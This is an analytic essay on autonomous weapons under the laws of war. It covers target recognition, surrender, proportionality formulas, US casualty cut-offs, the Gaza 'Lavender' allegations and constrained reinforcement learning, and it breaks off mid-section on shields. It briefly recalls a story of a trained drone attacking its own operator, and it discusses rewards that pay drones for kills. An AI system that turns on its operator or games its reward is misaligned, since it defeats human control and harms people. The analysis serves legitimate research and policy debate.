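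Investigators first suspected autonomy because the drones had computers but no antennas. The drone that killed the three was also flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This suggests nobody was steering by radio, but it does not show the drone could choose a target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and could navigate by images of the terrain. The code is much better evidence, though it comes from one side in the war. That the drone was aiming for the propane tanks is a further inference, because it hit a wall first and nobody saw which object it would have attacked.

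Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that, if the account is right, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The drone failed to navigate around a wall, and the reports do not support the view that it failed to tell civilians from soldiers. A better target recogniser would not necessarily have helped.

The choice of target would have been a problem even if the drone had flown perfectly. Civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target only when it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage (Schmitt, 2026, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*). A petrol station that fuels army lorries might meet that test, but this cannot be determined from the shape of a propane tank on camera. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had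 been aiming at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in its tests, and it is unclear why. The attack could still have been unlawful even if the recogniser never mistook anything else for a propane tank.

Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a drone can check a target with its camera before striking, unlike an artillery shell. This advantage depends on the drone's objective. If the drone is rewarded only for reaching a propane tank, nothing in its objective favors turning away when its camera shows people standing next to the tank.

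### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

Software can look for a propane tank by its fixed shape. Recognizing a protected person is harder, because a soldier can become one in a second without changing his clothes.

The ICRC doubts that machines can recognise surrender reliably, because soldiers have no single agreed way to signal it. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may also look to a sensor much like a man lifting his rifle to fire.

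*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that a machine does not need to infer whether a soldier intends to surrender. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so he must make that intention visible. The paper maintains that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and that some systems already do.

The reply is convincing about mind-reading, but software must do more than recognise a textbook gesture. The Russian soldier whom the Spartan Brigade's drone attacked in April 2026 had raised his hands and was also running. Software could have detected both without determining whether he was trying to escape or was simply terrified of the drone.

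The objective also affects how cautiously the software treats surrender. Suppose one soldier in 100 is surrendering, and a detector recognises 95 percent of surrenders but also raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the other soldiers. For each real surrender it detects, it will spare about five soldiers who are still fighting. Someone who wants to protect surrendering soldiers may find that acceptable. But if the system is scored by kills, sparing those five lowers its score, which gives the designers a reason to make the detector less sensitive. Soldiers might also learn to raise their hands at every drone, which would increase the pressure to ignore the gesture.

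Wounds are harder to judge, because a wound alone does not protect a person. Article 41 protects someone whose wounds make him incapable of defending himself, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers anyone an attacker *should* recognise as being in that condition, which depends on what the attacker can see or hear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares infantry clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast jet. The infantry are held to a higher legal standard because they can hear a man screaming and the pilot cannot.

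If applied carelessly, this would favour weapons with poor cameras, since they would be expected to recognise less. The duty to take precautions limits that, because it also covers the choice of weapon. In any case, a small drone hovering a few metres above a trench is closer to the infantryman's position than to the pilot's. The ICRC warns that sending out many anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

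A badly designed reward could make this worse. Under Ukraine's published values, killing an infantryman earns four points more than wounding one. If software were trained on those values and could earn the extra points after wounding a man, it would be rewarded for killing him with a second strike, and he would be an easy target because he could not run.

It can be just as hard to tell whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, because the answer can depend on motive, and acts with different motives may look identical on camera. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts.

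*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that software will have difficulty detecting many forms of participation in hostilities, such as keeping watch for fighters or directing mortar fire by phone. It suggests treating such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence, and concentrating on visible acts such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops. This rule is sensible and much stricter than targeting anybody with a rifle. The article notes that in some civil wars, civilians regularly carry weapons to protect themselves.

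The article is less persuasive about mistakes that an attacker expects. Its example is an enemy headquarters in a city with between five and ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill all the civilians. An autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers but probably also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that using the drone would not breach distinction, since the attacker directs it at the headquarters, and that the law would require the attacker to choose it over the bomb.

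This conclusion depends on what counts as the attack. If the attack is the whole raid, the dead cleaner is incidental harm, like a civilian killed beside a lawful target. But the ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person as a separate attack, so on its view the drone has attacked a cleaner. The comparison with the bomb still favors the drone if those are the only choices. But it is a poor reason to score the cleaner's death as collateral damage in the drone's objective, because the designers would then be rewarding a raid that succeeded partly by shooting people the software had misidentified.

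### Targeting weapons instead of people

All these difficulties concern the status of people, so one answer is to keep people off the target list. John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in 2006 that machines should target weapons and other machines, and that humans should decide whether to target people. He hoped that armed robots might then disarm an enemy without having to kill him.

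The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A hotel becomes a military objective when troops sleep in it and stops being one when they leave, which could happen while a drone is in the air, but a tank remains a military vehicle throughout the flight. Tanks are also much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than soldiers out of uniform are from civilians.

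The ICRC bases its case on ethics as well as on the risk of error. In an earlier statement, it said that ruling out human targets would help to "safeguard humanity". The campaign group Article 36 had argued for a similar prohibition in *Targeting people* (2019). These ethical arguments would still apply if the classifier made no mistakes.

One objection is that weapons usually have people in or near them. A drone that destroys a tank will probably kill its crew, even if they were about to climb out and surrender. Disarming a soldier by hitting his rifle would require extraordinary precision, and an ordinary explosive would kill him. A designer who listed "rifles" as the target class could therefore end up with an anti-personnel weapon. The ICRC's wording would probably cover such a weapon, because it applies to weapons *used* to attack people directly, whatever their target list contains.

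A system that targets objects can still kill the people inside them, but its objective does not reward their deaths. If a crew abandons its tank and runs, a drone rewarded only for destroying tanks gains nothing by chasing the crew. It may still destroy the empty tank for no military benefit, which is a risk with any objective that counts destroyed targets.

Autonomous weapons may also misidentify objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes an anti-tank weapon that might strike heavy construction vehicles, and argues that using it could be lawful if destroying the enemy's tanks were important enough. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. The ICRC's position is safer for civilians, but it would rule out some attacks in which the alternative weapon was worse.

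A ban on targeting people has the same drawback, since the drone in the headquarters example might kill fewer civilians than a bomb. In towns, the ICRC's argument is stronger for now, because an anti-personnel system would need a very low error rate among protected people, and the headquarters example only assumes that the drone would perform well. The ICRC's argument is weaker on a battlefield that civilians have left, where a much larger share of the people present are lawful targets, though soldiers there still surrender and get wounded.

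The ICRC also argues that a ban would fit present practice, in which armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects. The reported test near Bakhmut weakens this argument. In November 2026 the ICRC regretted that a UN weapons conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Two weeks later, Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a renewed look at a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

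Such a ban might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for propane tanks. The ICRC's other proposal would have covered it, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not a military object by nature.

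## Proportionality and the attempt to put it in numbers

A tank is military by nature, so distinction allows an attack on it even when its crew has parked it beside a block of flats. Proportionality may still forbid the attack if the expected harm to the people in the flats would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An autonomous weapon that has to follow this rule needs a numerical version of it, which the treaty does not provide.

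### The rule, phrase by phrase

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller divides the proportionality rule into three assessments. The attacker has to estimate the military advantage, estimate the incidental harm to civilians, and decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

Proportionality depends on *expected* harm. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Defense Daily infers that the strike was not illegal under the treaty.

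That inference doesn't quite follow, because ignorance excuses an attacker only if it is reasonable. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers often call this imaginary person the reasonable military commander. In Mosul, a reasonable commander might have waited, because bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Accounts conflict on whether the information available before the strike pointed to a high risk to civilians.

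Civilian *harm* covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. In the 2018 article *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter points out that the outer limits of this harm are unclear. Smoke from a burning factory can make people ill, and survivors may suffer psychologically for years, but states have never agreed on how much of this counts.

The *military advantage* is what an attack does for the attacker's operations, and enemy deaths are not in themselves an advantage. Suppose 20 soldiers hold a bridge that an army must cross tonight, and another 20 are in a distant barracks, due to go home next week. Killing either group adds 20 to a body count, but the first attack opens the bridge while the second achieves almost nothing. The second attack could therefore justify far less harm to civilians. Winter similarly describes the gain from destroying a tank as the friendly lives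 and property it would otherwise have destroyed.

The words *concrete and direct* rule out vague or distant benefits, though tribunals have not always been strict about this. A claims commission found an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station proportionate partly because Ethiopia intended it to pressure Eritrea to accept a ceasefire. Winter doubts whether this kind of political advantage should count.

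Proportionality also depends on how much fighting counts as one *attack*. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the advantage means the advantage "from the attack considered as a whole" and not from isolated parts of it. Winter lists 11 other states with similar positions. This reading is reasonable because a diversionary raid may achieve nothing where it takes place and still save the main force. But an attack is much smaller than a war. If attackers could count winning the war as the advantage, almost any number of civilian deaths would look proportionate.

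Anyone who takes a broad view of the advantage should take an equally broad view of the harm. The legal scholar Rebecca Barber, whom Winter cites, calls it a "logical inconsistency" to widen only one. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses the words "clearly excessive" and "overall" advantage, but it defines when an individual commits a crime. The ICRC insisted during the drafting that "overall" did not change the underlying rule.

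### A price, a ceiling or a set of examples

A designer could write the rule as a fixed *penalty* for each expected civilian death and allow an attack only if the advantage exceeds the total penalty. Another option is a *ceiling*, which forbids any attack expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The table compares a penalty of 2 per death with a ceiling of 5 deaths.

| Target | Advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Price of 2 per death | Ceiling of 5 |
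|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone lookout | 3 | 4 | 3 − 8 = −5, refuse | allow |
| Ammunition depot | 30 | 12 | 30 − 24 = 6, allow | refuse |
| Enemy headquarters | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 − 800 = 200, allow | refuse |

This penalty per death allows a strike that kills 400 people at the headquarters, and it would allow one that kills 4,000 if the headquarters were worth 10,000. Raising the penalty to 3 would protect the people around this headquarters but not those around one worth 2,000. For any penalty and any number of deaths, a large enough advantage would still allow the strike.

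The treaty sets no maximum either, so the formula departs less from the law than it may seem to. Heller thinks that if the target were someone like Osama bin Laden, only massive incidental damage would be excessive. The bigger danger is that the side that wants to attack also decides what the target is worth. If a planner doubles the value of the headquarters, he doubles the number of civilian deaths the formula permits.

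A ceiling on civilian deaths does not depend on how highly the planner values the target, but it ignores military advantage. It allows an attack that kills four civilians to remove one lookout, even though that could well be unlawful, and rules out an attack on the depot that could well be lawful.

A ceiling on each attack also fails to limit the deaths from a whole operation. If an operation consists of ten attacks, each expected to kill four civilians, every attack passes the ceiling of 5, yet the operation is expected to kill 40. A planner whose single large attack fails the test could split it into ten smaller ones that pass. If the army then claims the combined advantage of all ten, Barber's argument implies that it must also count all 40 deaths. A second ceiling for the whole operation would help if someone kept a running total. The penalty for each death does not have this problem,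 because it counts every death, whichever attack causes it.

Averaging can also hide a risk of many deaths. A strike with a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 40 people has four expected deaths, so it passes too.

The remaining option is to train software on examples instead of writing a formula. Lawyers or officers judge a large number of cases, and the software learns to reproduce their verdicts. Nobody then has to state a value for a life, but the verdicts still imply one, or several that conflict. The software also learns any habit the lawyers or officers shared, such as accepting whatever value the planner gave the target.

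### How the United States estimated and capped civilian deaths

Armed forces were estimating civilian harm in numbers long before anyone proposed that a weapon should do it alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes an analysis with up to five levels. The analyst starts with an area around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon. If that area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst considers more specific weapons and tighter restrictions on their use, which usually shrink the danger area. If civilians are still inside the area at the fifth level, the analyst uses tables of population density to estimate how many would die or be injured.

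People may still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing in the open can have up to a ten percent chance of being seriously wounded.

The Joint Chiefs summarise the method in five questions: (1) Has somebody positively identified the target? (2) Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? (3) Could another weapon or method spare them? (4) If not, how many casualties are expected? (5) Would the harm be excessive, and must a higher commander decide? Tables of weapon effects and population density help answer questions 2 to 4. Identifying the target depends on observing and analysing it, and a person has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

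The method has gaps that matter for any machine that would rely on it. It does not account for secondary explosions, which the Joint Chiefs say nobody can consistently predict. A secondary explosion made the Mosul strike so deadly. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The estimate cannot catch that mistake, because if analysts take a family of five for a group of fighters, the family adds nothing to the expected civilian deaths.

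For several years, American commanders also worked with a ceiling on non-combatant casualties, called the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that it began with a strike called off on 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. Gersten says the aim was to settle such arguments, so that a general with a limit of six could go ahead after seeing four people near the target.

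The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten recalls a limit of 30 for bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The cut-off value determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. An officer who expected more deaths than the cut-off allowed had to ask a superior for approval, in some cases the defense secretary or the president. A strike above the cut-off could therefore be lawful, and one below it could be unlawful if the target had very little military value. David Deptula, a retired general, says a cut-off of zero "far exceeds the standards of international law". He thinks it also backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

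Referral may have been a weak check. Gersten says he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin to ask for a limit of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. If approval was that predictable, the limit may have delayed some strikes without preventing them, though perhaps Gersten asked only when he had a strong case.

The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it did not find them effective or useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that a number forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians.

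Both sides of this dispute need to know whether the estimates were accurate, but few people seem to have checked. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, said that the military never compares anticipated deaths with actual deaths, and that his team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon replied that isolating how well one tool works is generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, called such checks practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ. If the true toll is typically three times the estimate, a limit of 5 estimated deaths will allow strikes that kill 15 people.

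An autonomous weapon could use the American limit on expected deaths, but it could not telephone Austin. For the limit to constrain a weapon that is out of contact, its designers have to decide beforehand that it will hold fire when it expects more deaths than the limit allows.

### The ceilings reported in Gaza

The most serious allegations about limits on civilian deaths concern Israel's war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, with little human oversight. Unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked, and that it had accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders.

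The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said it weighed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

By Abraham's account, Lavender chose names but did not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. People approved the strikes and set the ceilings. If the figures are right, they are hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, because the label "junior militant" gives little indication of the advantage of killing a particular man. One may be about to fire a rocket, while another may have done nothing for the group in months. The figures also contrast sharply with the usual American limit of zero for a low-level commander.

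A high limit on civilian deaths per strike becomes more dangerous when software supplies names quickly. A limit of 15, applied to separate strikes on 1,000 men, would allow 15,000 civilian deaths without any strike exceeding it. This calculation does not estimate how many civilians were killed, but it shows the same failure as the ten small attacks.

Three more pieces came out in autumn 2026. *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (Overton, 2026) describes a documentary in which members of the Israeli military testify about AI targeting and civilian deaths. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment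 look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, summarised that article in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026). According to the summary, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told the cabinet after 48 hours that his forces had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. By day 35 the army had announced hitting 15,000 targets, about 430 a day.

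If the exchange took place as reported, the prime minister was treating the number of targets as a measure of success, as American commanders had treated body counts in Vietnam. The 15,000 targets include every kind, not only people Lavender had marked, so the total does not show how often the army used a ceiling of 15 or 20. But the pace of 430 targets a day makes Ben Daniel's argument more plausible, because it is difficult to give that many the individual assessment the army described.

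### Models trained to judge proportionality

Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has tried to train software to make the proportionality judgement itself. Maathuis's 2026 conference paper, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, describes each attack by four features. Civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible situations.

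The software sees one of these at random and labels it "proportional" or "disproportional". It receives 10 points if its answer matches what Maathuis calls the expert rule and loses 10 if it doesn't. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for each answer in each situation. After every answer it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

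Here s is the situation, a is the answer and r is the reward. The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the estimate. The last part of the formula adds the best value available in the next situation, s′, reduced by a factor γ. All values start at zero and α is 0.1, so the value of the first correct answer rises to 1 and the value of the first wrong answer falls to −1. After enough rounds, the software picks the correct answer every time.

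Maathuis tested two cases. One counted only physical injuries, and under the expert rule 34 situations were proportional and 20 were disproportional. The other also counted psychological harm, and the split was 32 to 22. Q-learning reached 100 percent accuracy in both cases.

A companion paper tried two other methods on the same 54 situations. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its table with the value of the answer it actually gives next, which may be an experimental one. PPO adjusts the probability of each answer in small, limited steps. Maathuis, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, reports these results:

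| Method | Physical harm only | With psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores show that the software recovered rules it had already been given. The labels came from a fixed set of rules based on Maathuis's earlier work with colleagues, and the evaluation covered the same 54 situations as the training. A programmer could have typed the 54 answers into a table and scored 100 percent without any learning. The Q-learning table also could not have handled an unfamiliar case, because the values for any situation absent from training would have stayed at their starting point of zero. In the companion paper, Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting and suggests adding more variables and data.

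SARSA's score of 44 percent is oddly low. If the labels were the same as in the Q-learning paper, answering "proportional" every time would have scored 63 percent (34 of 54 cases). Maathuis attributes the low score to SARSA's update rule and too little exploration. But she also reports that its total reward in training settled at about +48 per episode, which is possible only if it was right more often than wrong. It should not have done so much worse when tested on the same situations, so there may be a fault in the test or the code.

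The experiments also start after the hardest work, which is deciding that the deaths are "medium" and the advantage is "high". In the case with psychological harm, the expert rule changed only because its author edited it, which does not help to settle whether the law counts such harm. A more informative experiment would collect verdicts from many military lawyers on realistic cases, train the software on some of them and test it on the rest. It could also measure how often the lawyers disagree, since software can't match all of them when they do.

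### A proposal for the whole legal sequence

In their 2022 position paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a system that would cover proportionality along with the other legal tests. They did not build or test anything.

The proposed system would first list the attacks it could make and predict the possible results of each, with probabilities. It would then score every result for military advantage and for harm to civilians, using a model trained on human annotators' ratings. Weighting the scores by the probabilities gives an expected advantage, MA, and an expected incidental harm, IH, for each attack.

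Explicit rules would then filter the attacks. The system would discard any that broke a weapons treaty or fell short of the commander's goals. It would apply the duty to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage, and the duty to minimise harm. For proportionality, an attack would pass if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is a threshold for excessive harm. Finally, the system would rank the surviving attacks by military advantage.

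Kwik and colleagues want neural networks to make the predictions and readable rules to apply the law, so that a person can check the legal reasoning. This is an improvement on a single opaque model. If an attack has an expected harm of 3 and an advantage of 10, an investigator can see that it passed because the ratio of harm to advantage, 0.3, is below the limit of 0.4. But she can't see why the neural network scored the advantage at 10, which is the disputed judgement. With a score of 7, the ratio would have been about 0.43 and the attack would have exceeded the limit.

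The proportionality test, which compares the ratio of harm to advantage with a threshold p, is equivalent to applying a penalty of 1/p to each unit of harm. A threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to the penalty of 2 in the earlier table. Like the penalty, the test permits any number of deaths if the advantage is large enough.

The test for minimising harm uses the same ratio and selects the attack with the lowest one. Suppose one attack on a headquarters has an advantage of 10 and kills two civilians, while another has an advantage of 30 and kills five. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.17, so the system selects the attack that kills more people. A commander might defend that choice, since the law lets him consider military success when he decides what is feasible, but it is a strange result for a test meant to minimise harm. Holding fire has no ratio, because its advantage and its civilian deaths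 are both zero. These may be faults of a first sketch, and Kwik and colleagues left the technical details to later papers.

### Can a machine apply the rule at all?

Many critics of autonomous weapons think all such attempts must fail. Their argument has four premises:

1. To apply the rule, an attacker must compare civilian harm with military advantage.
2. Harm and advantage have no common unit.
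3. Their values depend on the circumstances, so nobody can fix them in advance.
4. Judging them afresh in each case takes human understanding, which machines lack.

If all four are true, a machine cannot apply the rule.

The comparison is not always necessary, because sometimes there is no civilian harm to weigh. Heller cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who point to missile defence and attacks on submarines, where few or no civilians are present. This reply is sound, but it covers the places where armed forces already use autonomous weapons, not the towns where the dispute matters most.

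Heller illustrates the lack of a common unit with an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard, in which an attack destroys one tank and kills four enemy soldiers but also wrecks vital civilian infrastructure. Jarna Petman, another critic, rejects any set ratio, such as one civilian death per combatant or three per tank. Winter answers that lives can serve as the unit. He measures harm by the lives an attack takes and the injuries it causes, and advantage by the lives it saves and the injuries it prevents. He borrows this idea from Michael Newton and Larry May, and adds the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's scheme for measuring pleasure and pain by intensity, duration, certainty and so on.

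Winter's unit works best for a target like a mortar that is shelling a village. If destroying the mortar saves 12 people and kills one, the comparison is easy. The unit works less well for a bridge. Destroying a bridge may delay an advance and so affect a battle next month, but the number of lives saved is then mostly guesswork. Heller, though he defends autonomous weapons, thinks such quantification is not always possible and is inherently value-laden.

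A common unit would not settle what "excessive" means either. Winter treats an attack as proportionate if the gain exceeds the harm, which would let an army kill 11 civilians to save 12 of its own soldiers. The treaty does not say that harm is acceptable up to the point of equality. Winter notes that governments already put a value on life, such as the $9.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. But that figure helps a government decide how much to spend on protecting its own public, not how many foreigners it may kill. The German commission on self-driving cars, which Winter also cites, let manufacturers programme cars to reduce the number of injuries but declined to write general rules for choosing between lives.

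The critics' best point is that the values depend on circumstances. Peter Asaro argues that they are not fixed, and that the moral judgement itself partly sets them. Even lawyers who are open to autonomous weapons agree that military advantage is harder to program than civilian harm. Heller accepts that software could run the existing methods for estimating civilian harm, but he quotes Michael Schmitt's view that machines are unlikely to make robust assessments of advantage in the near future. The bridge in the earlier example shows why, since its value depends on whether the army still intends to cross tonight, which a drone's camera cannot see.

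Winter responds that lawyers, ethicists and officers would choose the values together, calmly and before deployment, instead of leaving the choice to one frightened soldier. States might also agree to give civilian harm extra weight. This could produce better values on average, but it does not answer Asaro's objection, because a committee that sets the values in peacetime won't know about a later change of plan.

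On human understanding, Heller replies that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and military lawyers have themselves questioned whether soldiers can apply such an ambiguous test. Distance makes the test harder to apply, since a cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes while civilians come and go below. Heller is probably right that people apply the rule badly, but that doesn't show that a machine applies it well. Machines also add a risk, because different commanders make different mistakes, while one wrong weight in the software will make every drone that runs it repeat the same mistake until somebody notices.

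The premise that machines lack understanding is also weaker than it was in 2018, when Winter assumed that they would be unable to make such judgements for decades. Language models can now discuss the facts of an attack and give reasons for a verdict, although that does not make the verdict reliable.

Heller's most practical argument is that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders, so fewer of their attacks will raise the problem. He even says that a tiny drone that kills one commander with a few grams of explosive will always be proportionate, because the expected civilian damage is zero. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, warn against this kind of inference. They are writing about the decision to go to war, but their distinction between precision as a property of a weapon and proportionality as a judgement about a situation applies here too. A precise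 charge that destroys one transformer may still cut off a hospital's electricity. The tiny drone also has to find the right man, and the Joint Chiefs' footnote suggests that most of the harm begins with mistakes at this step.

The critics' argument is much stronger against a weapon that weighs the military advantage itself than against one that enforces a limit somebody else has set. Suppose a commander judges that destroying a certain depot tonight would justify at most three civilian deaths. She can give the drone that limit, an area, a time, and a cap on civilian deaths for the whole operation. The drone then has to estimate how many people are near the depot and hold fire if the attack would probably kill more than three of them. It doesn't have to work out why the limit is three. It does need some way to detect that the depot is already empty, because destroying it would then no longer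 justify three deaths.

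## Limits as constraints in reinforcement learning

When people write a drone's rules by hand, a cap of three civilian deaths can be one of them. A drone trained by reinforcement learning instead follows a learned policy, which contains no readable rules and so has no obvious place for the cap. Designers can train the policy to stay within the cap, or put a second program between the policy and the weapon to block forbidden actions. Researchers have developed both kinds of method mostly on simulated robots, but in November 2026 a team based mainly in Istanbul compared several such methods on simulated air strikes.

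### A budget for harm

Most of this work starts from the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget for the total cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the learner's problem as

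maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the average total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the budget. A task can have several costs, such as civilian deaths and damaged homes, each with its own budget. A discount factor γ just below 1 usually makes later rewards and costs count slightly less than early ones.

Because the harm budget is separate from the reward, the amount of harm allowed does not rise with the target's value, as it does under a fixed penalty for each death.

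But the budget limits only the average number of deaths, so it can allow strikes that are individually too risky. For example, a drone might be able to strike the same kind of depot every night. A strike earns 10 points and has a 20 percent chance of killing a civilian, while standing down earns nothing and harms nobody. If the budget is 0.05 deaths a night, the highest-scoring policy is to strike on one night in four, chosen at random. This earns an average of 2.5 points a night and uses the whole budget. The strikes the drone carries out are no safer than the ones it skips, so if a 20 percent chance of killing a civilian is too high for this depot, every one of them is unacceptable.

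### A penalty that adjusts itself

The simplest way to train within a budget is to deduct a penalty for each unit of cost and let the training program find the right size. This is the Lagrangian method. The learner tries to maximise

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is the penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the method as turning one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones with adjusted rewards. Each round of training has three steps:

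1. The learner runs a batch of missions with its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. If the average cost is above d, the program raises λ. If it is below d, the program lowers λ, but never below zero.
3. The learner changes its policy to earn more reward after the deduction of λ for each unit of cost.

A strike on the depot is worth 10 − 0.2λ points after the penalty. If λ starts at 1, a strike is worth 9.8, so the drone attacks every night and the cost of 0.2 exceeds the budget. The program keeps raising λ in response. Once λ passes 50, standing down scores higher than striking, so the cost drops to zero and the program lowers λ again. λ ends up staying close to 50, and the designers do not have to guess that value in advance.

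The trainers in Colonel Hamilton's story had to guess how many points to deduct when the drone attacked its operator. A Lagrangian method would have raised the deduction until such attacks were rare enough to meet the set limit.

The drawback of Lagrangian methods is that the learner discovers the limit by breaking it. According to *ProSh* (2025), these methods move towards a safe policy but do not formally guarantee safety, either during training or in the final policy.

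### Smaller, safer steps

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues proposed, is designed to keep the policy within the budget at every update. The learner runs missions with its current policy and uses the results to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost. These estimates are reliable only for policies close to the current one, so the learner considers only policies in a "trust region" around it. It picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. If no policy in the region meets the budget, the learner ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

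Achiam's team proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest average change in expected cost that switching to the new policy's actions causes in any one situation. The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible overshoot is 140. If each step's cost is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so in that case the theorem rules nothing out. Smaller updates or shorter tasks would tighten the bound. The method kept simulated walking robots within their limits, which is better evidence for it than the theorem, but it needs more computation than simpler methods.

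### Shields

A *shield* blocks forbidden actions, whatever the policy has learned, without changing the learning method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. One to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

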